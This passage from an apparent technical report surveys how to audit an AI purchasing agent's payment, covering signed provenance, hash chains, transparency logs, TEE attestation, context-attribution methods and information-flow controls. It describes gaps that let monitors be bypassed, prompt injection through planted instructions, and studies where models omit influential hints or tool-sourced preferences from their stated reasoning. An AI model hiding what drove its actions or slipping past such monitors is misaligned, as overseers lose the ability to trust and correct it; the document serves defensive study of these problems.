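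The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a specification for recording a file's origin. The file's creator attaches a signed record that contains a hash of the content and statements about where it came from and how it was edited. The format is best known for photographs and video but also supports PDF files. Because the signature stays with the file, the manufacturer could check an invoice weeks later without needing a witness to its delivery.

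A fraudster can sign a forged invoice with their own certificate, so the manufacturer has to know in advance which certificate belongs to the supplier. It also has to be suspicious of unsigned invoices, because removing a signature is easy, even though many honest suppliers never add one.

The signature covers the PDF, but the agent's software usually extracts the text and gives the model only that. To check that this text came from the signed PDF, an auditor would have to repeat the extraction with the same software and compare the result with the recorded context, much as VET's checker repeats the extraction of results from web responses.

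### When the source itself is wrong

Suppose the fraudster changed the directory entry before the lookup. A notary would sign for a real session, a TEE proxy would attest a real exchange, and the directory would put a valid signature on the stranger's account number. All of this evidence would correctly show where the false number came from.

With evidence of origin, the manufacturer could still tell whether the answer was swapped inside the software firm or came from a corrupt directory, which it could not tell from the firm's own log. In this case, the evidence would show that the firm did not change the answer, and the investigation could turn to the directory's owner.

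Choosing a better source would also help. The directory only holds what suppliers, or people posing as them, have submitted. The bank that holds the account knows more directly who owns it. A signed statement from that bank would probably have exposed the stranger, even with a signature no stronger than the directory's.

Connecting digital records to physical facts is still a research problem. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure is working on ways to bind data to its sources and prove claims about the data without disclosing it. The centre was announced on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the UK research agency ARIA. Its main example is a supplier whose agent makes claims about production, emissions and finances that the buyer's agent cannot check. The centre has not yet published results.

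### Signed facts as a condition of payment

All the evidence described so far helps the manufacturer find out what went wrong after the money has gone. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting signed facts before the agent can act, based on how institutions control professionals. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and other independent checks, but the pharmacy does not examine the doctor's reasoning.

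Under this scheme, the purchasing agent could not make payments on its own. It would declare the payment to a separate program, the hub, which would reply with a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent would then collect a signed statement of each fact from an independent source. Each statement would have to include the identifier, so the agent could not reuse a statement from an earlier payment, and an expiry time, so it could not save a statement for later. The hub would check the statements against a fixed policy. If the policy allowed the payment, the hub would make it or give the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise, the hub would refuse.

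Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are prescribing drugs and releasing software. For a software release, the policy requires passing tests, two reviewer approvals and no serious security flaws, each confirmed by a different system. A payment policy could require the manufacturer's purchasing system to confirm that it owes the supplier €18,400, and the receiving bank to confirm that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent's declaration would have to include the account number, or someone could obtain approval for one account and send the money to another. The manufacturer, not the software firm, should control the hub.

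*TessPay* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments for an agent's own work. It uses TLSNotary to record the agent's instructions, model call and tool call, and an escrow contract checks the combined proof before releasing the fee. A payment system could require these proofs of where the messages came from and also apply Salfeld-Nebgen's policy, which tests the claims in them.

The added protection requires every source to provide signed statements, so it faces the same adoption problem as Sello. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the delay and engineering work may be excessive for routine actions. Facts can also change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time reduces that risk. The hub does not verify that the agent is pursuing its owner's goal, so an agent could still cause harm through a series of payments that each meet the policy.

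Salfeld-Nebgen also says that the hub verifies who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true. If the stranger had used forged papers to open the account in the supplier's name, the bank would confirm the match in good faith and the hub would release the money.

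## How are the steps of a whole run joined into one record?

A receipt covers one model call and a notarized session covers one lookup, so neither would reveal a second lookup that the software firm had withheld. To rule this out, the firm has to commit to all the steps in the run and their order.

### Chaining the invoice run

Suppose the firm's software makes a numbered entry for each step:

1. The opening context, with the system prompt, stored notes, the manufacturer's instruction and the email
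2. The model's request to look up the account
3. The directory's answer
4. The payment order
5. The bank's confirmation
6. The closing message

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, a system for checking and recording what agents do, use the rule

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad c_0 = H(\emptyset),$$

where $m_i$ is the hash of entry $i$ and $\emptyset$ is an empty string. The last value, $c_6$, is the head of the chain. It is only as long as a single hash, but it depends on all six entries.

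Suppose the manufacturer's auditor received $c_6$ on the day of the payment. If the firm later changes the account number in entry 3, then $m_3$, $c_3$ and every chain value after $c_3$ change. Swapping entries 3 and 4 also changes the head, because each entry then has a different number and predecessor. Removing entry 5 changes it too, because entry 6 then builds on $c_4$. The auditor can detect any of these changes by recomputing the chain and comparing the result with $c_6$.

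Without an outside copy of the head, the chain offers much less protection because, as Duddu and colleagues point out, anyone can compute a consistent head for a forged record. If the bank's confirmation included a warning that the account was not in the supplier's name, the firm could delete entries 5 and 6 and present $c_4$ as the head, and the four remaining entries would form a valid chain. It could also change the account number in entry 3, recompute everything from $c_3$ onwards in a fraction of a second, and hand over the new chain.

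Someone outside the firm therefore has to hold the head. If the firm deposits it only at the end of the run, an employee can rewrite any entry before then. Depositing each value as soon as the software computes it leaves the employee only a moment to do so.

A closing entry helps show whether the end of a record is missing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format from the company CyberSecAI, requires one for every session, so a chain that stopped at the payment order would be visibly unfinished. That would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of wrongdoing, because the agent may have crashed.

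### Merkle trees and transparency logs

Proving that a single entry belongs to a hash chain can take a lot of data. To link entry 3 to the head $c_6$, the firm has to supply $c_2$ and the hashes of entries 4, 5 and 6. In a chain of a million entries, the proof could require almost a million hashes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the calculation is

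$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

To prove that the tree contains entry 3, the firm supplies the entry along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, proving inclusion among a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

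The keeper of a transparency log adds entries to such a tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Besides inclusion proofs, the keeper can produce a similarly short consistency proof, which shows that the log with today's root begins with all the entries in the log with yesterday's root. An auditor who saved yesterday's root would therefore notice if the keeper had altered or removed an old entry.

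A dishonest keeper could still show the manufacturer one version of the log and the bank another. The manufacturer and the bank can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. If neither version extends the other, the two signatures prove that the keeper cheated.

The software firm could submit only the head of each run to the log, which would reveal nothing about the invoice to other readers. The log would then fix the run's contents from that date, but it would not show that they were true. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) distinguishes attestation, which concerns whether a record is authentic, from a transparency log, which concerns whether the record existed when its owner claims. The paper recommends logs that follow SCITT, an architecture under development at the IETF. SCITT's documents call an inclusion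 proof a "receipt", which is easy to confuse with a receipt for a model or tool call.

### What the schemes record, and who signs

Several proposals from 2026 apply these tools to agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026, revised in August) proposes a common format for signed transcripts. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that signs each prompt and chains the agent's memory. The system extends a platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) joins a signed record of an agent's actions to an attestation of the machine. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed *TRACE*, a format that puts evidence about an agent's work into one signed record.

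| Scheme | What it records about inputs | Who signs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele | Text of messages and tool outputs | Whoever produces the record | Draft format |
| Sharif | Optional hash of the input to each action | Signature optional | Draft format |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Signed prompts and a chain that covers tool results | The agent | Tested on sample attacks |
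| Sokolov | Inputs and tool calls, but the hardware signature covers only the outcome | The agent's software and a security chip | Tested on an emulated chip |
| Duddu and colleagues (KNOX) | Hash of the input to every model call, plus tool outputs | A TEE | Tested on real hardware with simulated tools |
| *TRACE* | One hash of the tool transcript and the number of calls | A key backed by hardware attestation | Version 0.1 |

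The transcript format would give the manufacturer the most readable evidence, because it can hold the actual email and the directory's answer. But its message entries come only from a "user" or an "assistant". The system prompt would have to go into an event entry or an extra field, so a transcript could follow the format and still omit it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele acknowledge that the signature also cannot reveal changes made before signing. An optional field names the recording tool, which would help the manufacturer find out whether the agent had recorded itself.

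Storing hashes instead of text protects confidential material, but the firm must still keep the originals. *VOLT Protocol* (2026), another draft, stores tool outputs as separate attachments and puts their hashes in the chain. The firm could then disclose the directory's answer without revealing the system prompt. In Sharif's format, the input hash is optional, so a valid trail could fix the order of all six steps without including a hash of what the agent had read.

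Who controls the signing key matters as much as what the record contains. Rajagopalan and Rao state that a chain verifies if and only if nobody has tampered with it. That is reasonable for an intruder who can access the agent's memory but not its keys, but a software firm that held the agent's key could rewrite the chain and sign it again. The paper reports detecting every attack, with no false alarms, in tests covering six categories of attack, but it mainly addresses prompt injection and manipulated context, not a dishonest operator.

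In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft submitted to the IETF, the operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. The custodian can prevent later changes to the log but still depends on the operator to describe each step honestly.

Sokolov describes this problem with self-reporting as "the witness is also the suspect". His remedy uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of the software a machine has loaded. The chip signs those measurements together with a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce from the checker. In a small test, the checker accepted a valid record and flagged a changed model measurement and a replayed signature. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature.

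The test used a software emulation of the chip and a made-up value in place of a real model's measurement. It shows that the protocol works, but not that it would hold up on a machine the operator controls. Because the chip's signature covers only the outcome, the firm could replace the email in the record without invalidating the signature. If the chip signed the head of the run's hash chain instead, the signature would cover the inputs too.

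### KNOX

KNOX records more of the run than the other schemes. Duddu and colleagues, who developed it at the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute in Canada, intended it for regulators who test agents before release. A run proceeds as follows:

1. A planner model reads the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside documents, and writes a list of expected tool calls.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the plan. It is the only model exposed to the tools' outputs.
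3. A monitor checks each tool call that the executor proposes, blocks it if it departs from the plan, and records the call and the decision.
4. For every model call, the system hashes the model's weights, its full input and its output.
5. The hardware signs the chain's head together with a hash of the run's structure.

The structure hash matters when a run involves several agents. If the planner divides the work among three agents and the operator hands over the records of only two, the structure will not match the signed hash.

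The planner, executor and monitor run in an Intel TDX virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA H100. The hardware signs only once per run, which took about 4 milliseconds, because a signature on the head covers every entry. Running all the checks and making the record added 0.023% to 0.083% to a single agent's running time, and at most 0.419% when several agents worked in parallel. These figures exclude the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The tools were functions that returned placeholder responses, so the tests did not measure performance with long documents or slow outside services.

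The purchasing agent would need a looser version of the monitor. KNOX allows a tool call only if its parameters match the plan exactly, but a plan based only on the instruction to pay approved invoices cannot include the account number, so the monitor would block the payment order. Blocking it is acceptable in a regulator's test, where the number of blocked actions is a result, but not in a live payment system. The firm could instead allow payments to whatever account the directory returned and keep the same recording method.

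### TRACE

TRACE has the most industry support of these schemes. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE developed it with help from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August that it would take over governance, and that technical work would take place at the Coalition for Secure AI. In Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, an OPAQUE executive argues that the vendor producing such evidence should not control the standard for it.

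A TRACE record identifies the model, the hardware, the measured software and the policy in force. It also contains a hash of the tool transcript and a count of tool calls. For the invoice run, the transcript would cover the lookup and the payment, and the count would be two. The published example has no field for a hash of the prompt, so a record like it would not commit to the system prompt or the manufacturer's instruction, and would commit to the email only if the agent had fetched it with a tool. Because one hash covers the whole transcript, the firm would have to disclose all of it to prove what the directory returned.

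The example also lists a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. An attestation of the agent's own machine could not confirm that hash if the model ran on someone else's servers. OPAQUE's chief executive told reporters that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did", but judging by the example, it would prove considerably less about what they had read.

The specification is unfinished. Its June release was a developer preview and came with a warning of incompatible changes before version 1.0. Support for a wider range of GPUs was planned for version 0.2. Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks. This suggests interest but is a poor measure of adoption, because automated build systems often download the same package many times.

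### Inputs that never reach the log

Completeness is the hardest property to establish. If the firm omitted a planted note about new bank details from entry 1, the chain would still verify and the log would still supply a valid inclusion proof.

Numbering the entries reveals a gap if someone removes one later. The SCITT profile requires a complete sequence for registration, so the custodian should refuse entry 6 if entry 5 has not arrived. But numbering can't reveal that the note is missing, because the recorder never handled it and so never numbered it. Numbers are more useful when another party assigns them. If the agent's record shows one lookup and the directory's own counter shows two, the firm has to explain the discrepancy.

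The firm could also hide a whole run. It might run the agent five times on the same invoice, get four refusals and then a payment order, and submit only the last run. If each run's opening entry contained the head of the previous run, the four refusals would be harder to hide, provided the firm had to use the same recorder every time.

Mandatory routing addresses the problem by making the recorder the only path to the model and the tools. KNOX does this with its monitor, but its tests show how a tool can get around one. In 100 cases, agents made forbidden requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The monitor stopped all the requests that passed through it but only 48% of those that came from inside a tool. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. Without them, a tool could read an unapproved file, and the record would include the tool's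 output but not the file it came from.

The overseer must also know that those restrictions were active. Duddu and colleagues concede that the hardware's signature does not directly prove this, and they leave a fix for future work. For now, an expert would have to confirm from the measured code that the software always applies the restrictions.

Cross-checking relies less on the firm's software. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by an identifier included in every request. Each service records the request it received rather than the agent's account of it. The manufacturer could then compare the firm's log with the directory's record of the lookup and the bank's record of the payment. Like Figuera's Sello protocol, this requires the services to take part. It does not help with a local memory file, because no outside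 service handled it.

An auditor could use the model provider's records to detect the missing note. If the provider signs a hash of each request, as Phala's gateway does, and the agent resends its whole context with each call, the auditor can rebuild the context for the payment order from entries 1 to 3 and check whether its hash matches the signed one. This only works if the log preserves the exact text and order of the request. The check misses anything the provider adds or stores on its own servers.

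An operator might also stop the machine before it signs anything. In KNOX, a crash discards the whole run, including any partly completed attestations. A dishonest firm could let the payment go through, shut down the virtual machine and blame a fault. The manufacturer would know about the payment from its bank, but would have no record of what the agent had read.

Sharif's format offers a partial answer by requiring systems that EU law classes as high-risk to record an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. If the firm deposits that entry in a transparency log before paying, a crash cannot erase it. The payment-approval hub that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes could enforce this by requiring an inclusion proof before releasing the money. The entry would also have to contain a hash of the full context, or it would prove only that the agent was about to pay.

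### Notes and summaries

Even a complete record of one run may not show where an input came from. Suppose the agent read a forged email in March and saved a note that the supplier had new bank details. In September, a new run loads the note from the agent's memory into its opening context. The record of that run can contain the exact text of the note but no trace of the email.

Rajagopalan and Rao address this by chaining changes to memory. Each update produces a new value,

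$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that authorised the update and $r$ is the result. Each memory also belongs to a named user or agent, and nobody else may change it. An intruder who inserted a note directly into storage would break the chain. The forged email would not, because the agent saved the note itself through an authorised update. The chain would still help an auditor find that update and, if the firm had kept the March record, the email behind it.

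Their chain covers the agent's stored state, which they distinguish from the text given to the model, so an auditor would also need a record of which notes the agent loaded before it paid. The *DARE Specification*, a design for agent software, sends all memory reads and writes through a gateway that records where each item came from. It would be simpler to store each note with the head of the run that produced it and the numbers of the entries it drew on. The auditor could then trace the September note back to the March email.

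Summaries are harder to trace. When the software condenses a long conversation, the log should treat this as a step of its own, with the old text as input and the summary as output. But the record cannot show which part of the old text led to which sentence. If $O(x)$ is the set of original sources behind a text $x$, the safest assumption about a summary $s$ of the texts in a set $S$ is

$$O(s) = \bigcup_{x \in S} O(x).$$

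For a summary of fifty invoices, that means at least fifty emails and fifty directory answers. Each new summary inherits this set and adds to it. An auditor could search the old texts for the stranger's account number, but that would not work for a sentence such as "this supplier's details are already verified", which the model might have written in its own words after reading several documents.

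Some summaries are also unreadable, such as the encrypted ones in Codex. The firm can hash such a summary and prove that it sent the same one again later, but an auditor would need OpenAI's help to read it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele note that encrypted reasoning in a transcript creates the same dependence on the provider.

A sensible precaution for the purchasing agent would be to keep account numbers out of notes and summaries and require a new directory lookup before every payment. If the payment order then contained a different number from the one the directory returned, the mismatch would be obvious even if nobody could read the summary.

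## Does a record of what the agent read show what it relied on?

Suppose the log has no gaps, and the manufacturer's auditor can rebuild the exact context behind the payment order. That context contains the system prompt, the agent's notes, fifty earlier invoices, the disputed email and the result of the directory lookup. One line may have determined the account number, and the agent might have placed the same order without most of the rest. The log shows that each input was present, but not which ones the agent relied on.

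An input's presence in the log can mislead readers about whether the agent relied on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software and found that agents may act even when the researchers withhold the evidence that should decide the matter. If the purchasing agent would have paid the account in the email whatever the directory returned, a signed directory answer in the log would wrongly suggest that the check influenced the payment.

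An auditor also can't establish what the agent relied on by searching the log for documents that match the payment order. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that support a statement from the sources that caused it. If the agent misread a digit of the account number in the email, no document supports the number it paid, but the email still caused the error.

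### Removing inputs to see what changes

To measure reliance, an auditor can delete part of the context and compute how likely the model would have been to produce the same action. As in Token-DiFR, the model scores the recorded response instead of writing a new one. The score for input $c_i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus c_i),$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $C$ is the full context. Researchers call this method leave-one-out.

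It fails when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the email and the directory's answer both gave the stranger's account, and the auditor obtained these (invented) results:

| Context | Probability of the payment order |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.95 |
| Without the email | 0.93 |
| Without the directory's answer | 0.94 |
| Without either | 0.01 |

Removing both the email and the directory's answer gives a score of 4.55, but removing only the email gives 0.02 and removing only the directory's answer gives 0.01, so each looks irrelevant on its own. The auditor would find this combined effect only by testing the pair, and fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, plus all the larger groups.

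The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this case by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The email raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.94 if it comes first, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 if it comes after the directory's answer. The average increase is 0.475, and the same calculation gives 0.465 for the directory's answer. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.94. An exact calculation requires testing every subset of the context, so in practice researchers sample the orders.

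ContextCite takes a cheaper route. It removes random subsets of the context, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if input $i$ was kept and 0 if it was left out, and the weight $w_i$ is that input's estimated effect. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. About a quarter of random subsets would lack both the email and the directory's answer, so both would receive large weights (3.9 and 3.7 in an ordinary fit to the four rows above). But a sum of separate effects cannot represent that either input alone would have been enough.

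In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on redundant inputs. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, then used each method to identify which 100-word passages had led an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to its wrong answer. The ranges cover three sets of documents. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained the instruction.

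| Method | Precision | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 182–464 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68–79% | 418–1,043 s |
| ContextCite, with 500 subsets | 72–90% | 362–648 s |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 s |
| Each passage on its own | 94–98% | 4–5 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 2–3 s |

TracLLM scores large groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and splits them in half until single passages remain. Giving the model each passage on its own did almost as well in about a hundredth of the time. That shortcut works when one passage is enough to produce the answer. It would fail if one note told the agent to use the account on file and another gave the account, because neither note alone would lead to the payment order. An auditor could sensibly start with the shortcut and use a slower method if no single input explains the action.

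Faster methods have their own weaknesses. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention came close to ContextCite on one model and did poorly on another. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates leave-one-out scores with a provable bound on the error, and its experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters. The bound covers only the error in estimating those scores, so redundant inputs would still look irrelevant.

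Deleting an input can also create a situation the agent never faced. The model might be less likely to act simply because a lookup request has no answer after it. When the dispute concerns a specific value, changing that value would be better than deleting it. The auditor could put a different account number in the email, leave the directory's answer unchanged, and see which number the model is now more likely to use.

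### Tracing an action through a whole run

An early input can affect an agent's final action through several later steps. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore use two stages in *The Why Behind the Action*. They first reveal the run to the model one entry at a time and note which entries most increase the probability of the final action. They then score each sentence in those entries by how much the probability falls without it and how much of the probability it produces on its own.

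One test agent was a financial assistant that was told to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. A log would have contained that message without marking it as important.

In 94% of cases, all five human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. The test covered only eight runs, and agreement with annotators shows that people find an explanation plausible, which is weaker than showing that it is true.

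Larger tests gave worse results. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, 2026) used language models to help label the main cause of an action in 1,351 runs. Leave-one-out ranked that cause first in 54% of cases. For unsafe actions, it did so in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when other steps came between them. The email in the invoice run belongs to the harder group because the agent looked up the account between reading the email and paying.

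This is difficult partly because one action can have several explanations. The manufacturer might ask which rule allowed the agent to pay, or where the account number came from, and the answers would point to different entries. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. Their main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, a closed model.

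Closed models pose a practical problem because, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes, services that offer a model only through an API typically do not provide the probabilities that leave-one-out needs. Liu and colleagues used small open-weight models as stand-ins:

| Method | Correct source ranked first | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on a stand-in | 32–45% | About 41 passes through the model |
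| ContextCite on a stand-in | 37–42% | 64 passes |
| The researchers' scoring method on a stand-in | 38–57% | 3 passes |
| The researchers' full system, with three stand-ins | 64.5% | 7.4 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole run | 60.4% | 14.1 seconds |

The best system was still wrong more than a third of the time. Liu and colleagues also caution that a correct answer identifies the basis for an action in the visible record, not the cause inside the model that acted. They say such results should support human judgment in consequential audits rather than replace it.

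An auditor can avoid stand-ins by sampling the original model repeatedly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent many times from a chosen step, with the model deciding afresh each time, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Each rerun also repeats every later decision, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. If new decisions at the payment step usually led to the right account, the error arose there, but if they almost never did, the cause lay earlier, perhaps in the email or the lookup.

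This method works without token probabilities, but it needs substitutes for the tools so that rerunning the agent a hundred times doesn't pay the invoice each time. Shah has validated it only on artificial cases with a known cause. Companies also change and retire their hosted models, so the original model may no longer be available when an auditor examines a six-week-old payment.

### Reliance and permission

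Even a perfect attribution would not show that anything had gone wrong, because a correct payment has to rely on the directory when the manufacturer's instruction contains no account number. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence Is Not Authority*, using requests such as a bank transfer to a named person. In 24 matched cases, they kept the authorised action the same but moved one required value, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. In all 24, this shifted an influence score that some security systems use to detect attacks towards "attack". On average, the shift was larger than when they changed the action to one the user had not authorised.

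The finding matters for tools that use attribution to block actions as they happen. *CausalArmor* (2026) activates its defence when leave-one-out scores suggest that an untrusted text has overridden the user. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check each proposed tool call by rerunning the agent with the tool outputs rewritten to weaken any instructions in them, and treat the call as suspect if the agent no longer proposes it. They report that no standard attack succeeded and that the method used about twice the usual number of tokens. In matched cases, however, Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

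An auditor should therefore ask separately which source the agent relied on for the payment and whether the manufacturer had allowed it to rely on that source. It would be normal for the agent to rely on the directory for the account number, but relying on the email would be a breach if the manufacturer had promised to use only the directory, even if the number was correct.

### The agent's own account

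Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some log formats keep it. Reading it takes far less work than running the model hundreds more times. The purchasing agent might have written that it was paying the account "confirmed by the directory", which would seem to answer the auditor's question directly.

Researchers test such statements by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint changed the answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen's team, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an auditor should not take detail as a sign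 of honesty.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that keeps only the agent's final message would omit most of them.

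These percentages depend on how researchers classify the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. That may be a fair defence of the model, but an auditor still needs the reasoning to name the source.

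The most relevant evidence for agents comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They put the same text about a person's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool result, and checked whether the answers of 15 open-weight models followed those preferences. When an answer followed the preference, every model was 8 to 77 percentage points less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the text came from a tool. Across all cases that included a preference, every model was also more likely to follow it without saying so when the text came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

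The questions were about opinions rather than payments, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance instead of letting the models choose them. But the purchasing agent gets the directory's answer through tools, and often the email and its notes too, so its reasoning may be least informative about the inputs that matter most in the dispute.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a method that finds cases where the written reasoning leaves out important parts of the decision.

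Asking the agent afterwards what it relied on is even less reliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, asking for citations identified few of the malicious passages, and they note that a planted instruction can also steer the citations. A compromised model may also invent a justification for what it did, as He and colleagues warn.

The agent's explanation is more useful as a claim to test. If the agent cites the directory in its reasoning, the auditor can change the account number in the directory's answer and see whether the payment order changes too. If the order stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

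### Limiting which inputs can decide an action

A firm can build the agent so that some inputs cannot determine some actions, instead of estimating reliance afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places this approach in the older tradition of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. It describes two such systems for agents. CaMeL separates the plan of action from the data that the plan handles. FIDES labels data for confidentiality and integrity, meaning how far the system should trust the data, and enforces rules about these labels while the agent runs.

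A purchasing agent built like CaMeL could work as follows:

1. The model reads only the manufacturer's instruction and writes a short program: read the invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account, and pay.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source.
3. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for example that the account number must come from the directory.

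The email could not add a step to the program, and a number copied from the email would fail the check. The interpreter would have ruled out the email as the source of the account number, so the auditor would not need 64 model runs to test for that. But the email would still supply the supplier's name, so it could influence which directory entry the program looked up.

This protection lasts only while the labels stay attached. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters the model's context, for instance through a summary. If an agent read the labelled account number and typed it into a new message, the number in that message would have no known source. The paper proposes TACIT, a system that checks the agent's code before it runs and never shows the model sensitive data in plain text.

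Influence can also travel without any value being copied. A sentence in the email that says the invoice is overdue might lead the agent to pay today instead of waiting for approval, although no word of it appears in the payment order. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tracking system called NeuroTaint and compares it with FIDES:

| Test scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with indirect influence on the agent's choices | Detected 37 | Detected 17 |
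| 140 where the untrusted input did not affect the action | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| 14 harmless ones with several sources or overlapping topics | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

The comparison comes from the rival system's developers, who may have chosen scenarios that suit it. Even so, NeuroTaint failed every harmless case in the last group. The email and the directory's answer overlap in the same way because both concern the supplier's bank account. NeuroTaint might therefore report that the email influenced the payment when it had not.

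Strict separation also reduces how many tasks the agent completes. When He and colleagues tested CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but task performance fell by about 20% and the agent used about five times as many tokens. With their own system, AttriGuard, performance fell by about 3%. They too were testing a competitor, but they plausibly attribute CaMeL's loss to making the plan before the agent has read anything, which prevents the plan from adapting to what the agent finds. Invoice payment follows much the same steps each time, so the loss there might be smaller than for open-ended work.

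### Attesting an attribution result

The receipts and logs described so far commit to inputs, outputs and software but not to attribution scores, which a scheme could add. A program in a TEE would take the committed context and payment order, run a specified removal test, and sign the scores together with hashes of the data, the model and the test's settings.

The signature would show that the software firm had not altered the scores. The manufacturer could also learn that the email had a large effect without seeing the firm's secret system prompt. If the agent used an open-weight model and the firm disclosed the whole context, the attestation would add little, because the auditor could run the test independently.

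Attestation would not make the method more accurate, because the TEE would sign a wrong attribution just as it would a correct one. The firm could also choose a test that suited it. For example, if the email and the directory's answer both contained the stranger's account, an honest leave-one-out test would give both inputs scores near zero. The manufacturer should therefore specify the test in the contract, including how it divides the context and whether it removes inputs in combination.

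A cryptographic proof could replace the TEE but would cost more. Solberg calculates that proving a 4,096-token model call costs 6.4 cents, so 64 removals from a context of that length would cost about $4. Solberg's system proves which tokens the model chose, so it would first need an extension to prove their probabilities.

Attesting an interpreter like CaMeL's would support a firmer claim, because the claim would not depend on an estimate of the model's behaviour. If an expert had read the interpreter's code and confirmed that it always applied the policy, the measurement would be evidence that the email could not have supplied the account number directly. The claim would cover only the influences that the policy blocks, and would not explain why the agent decided to pay the invoice.

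## How can manipulated context pass every check?

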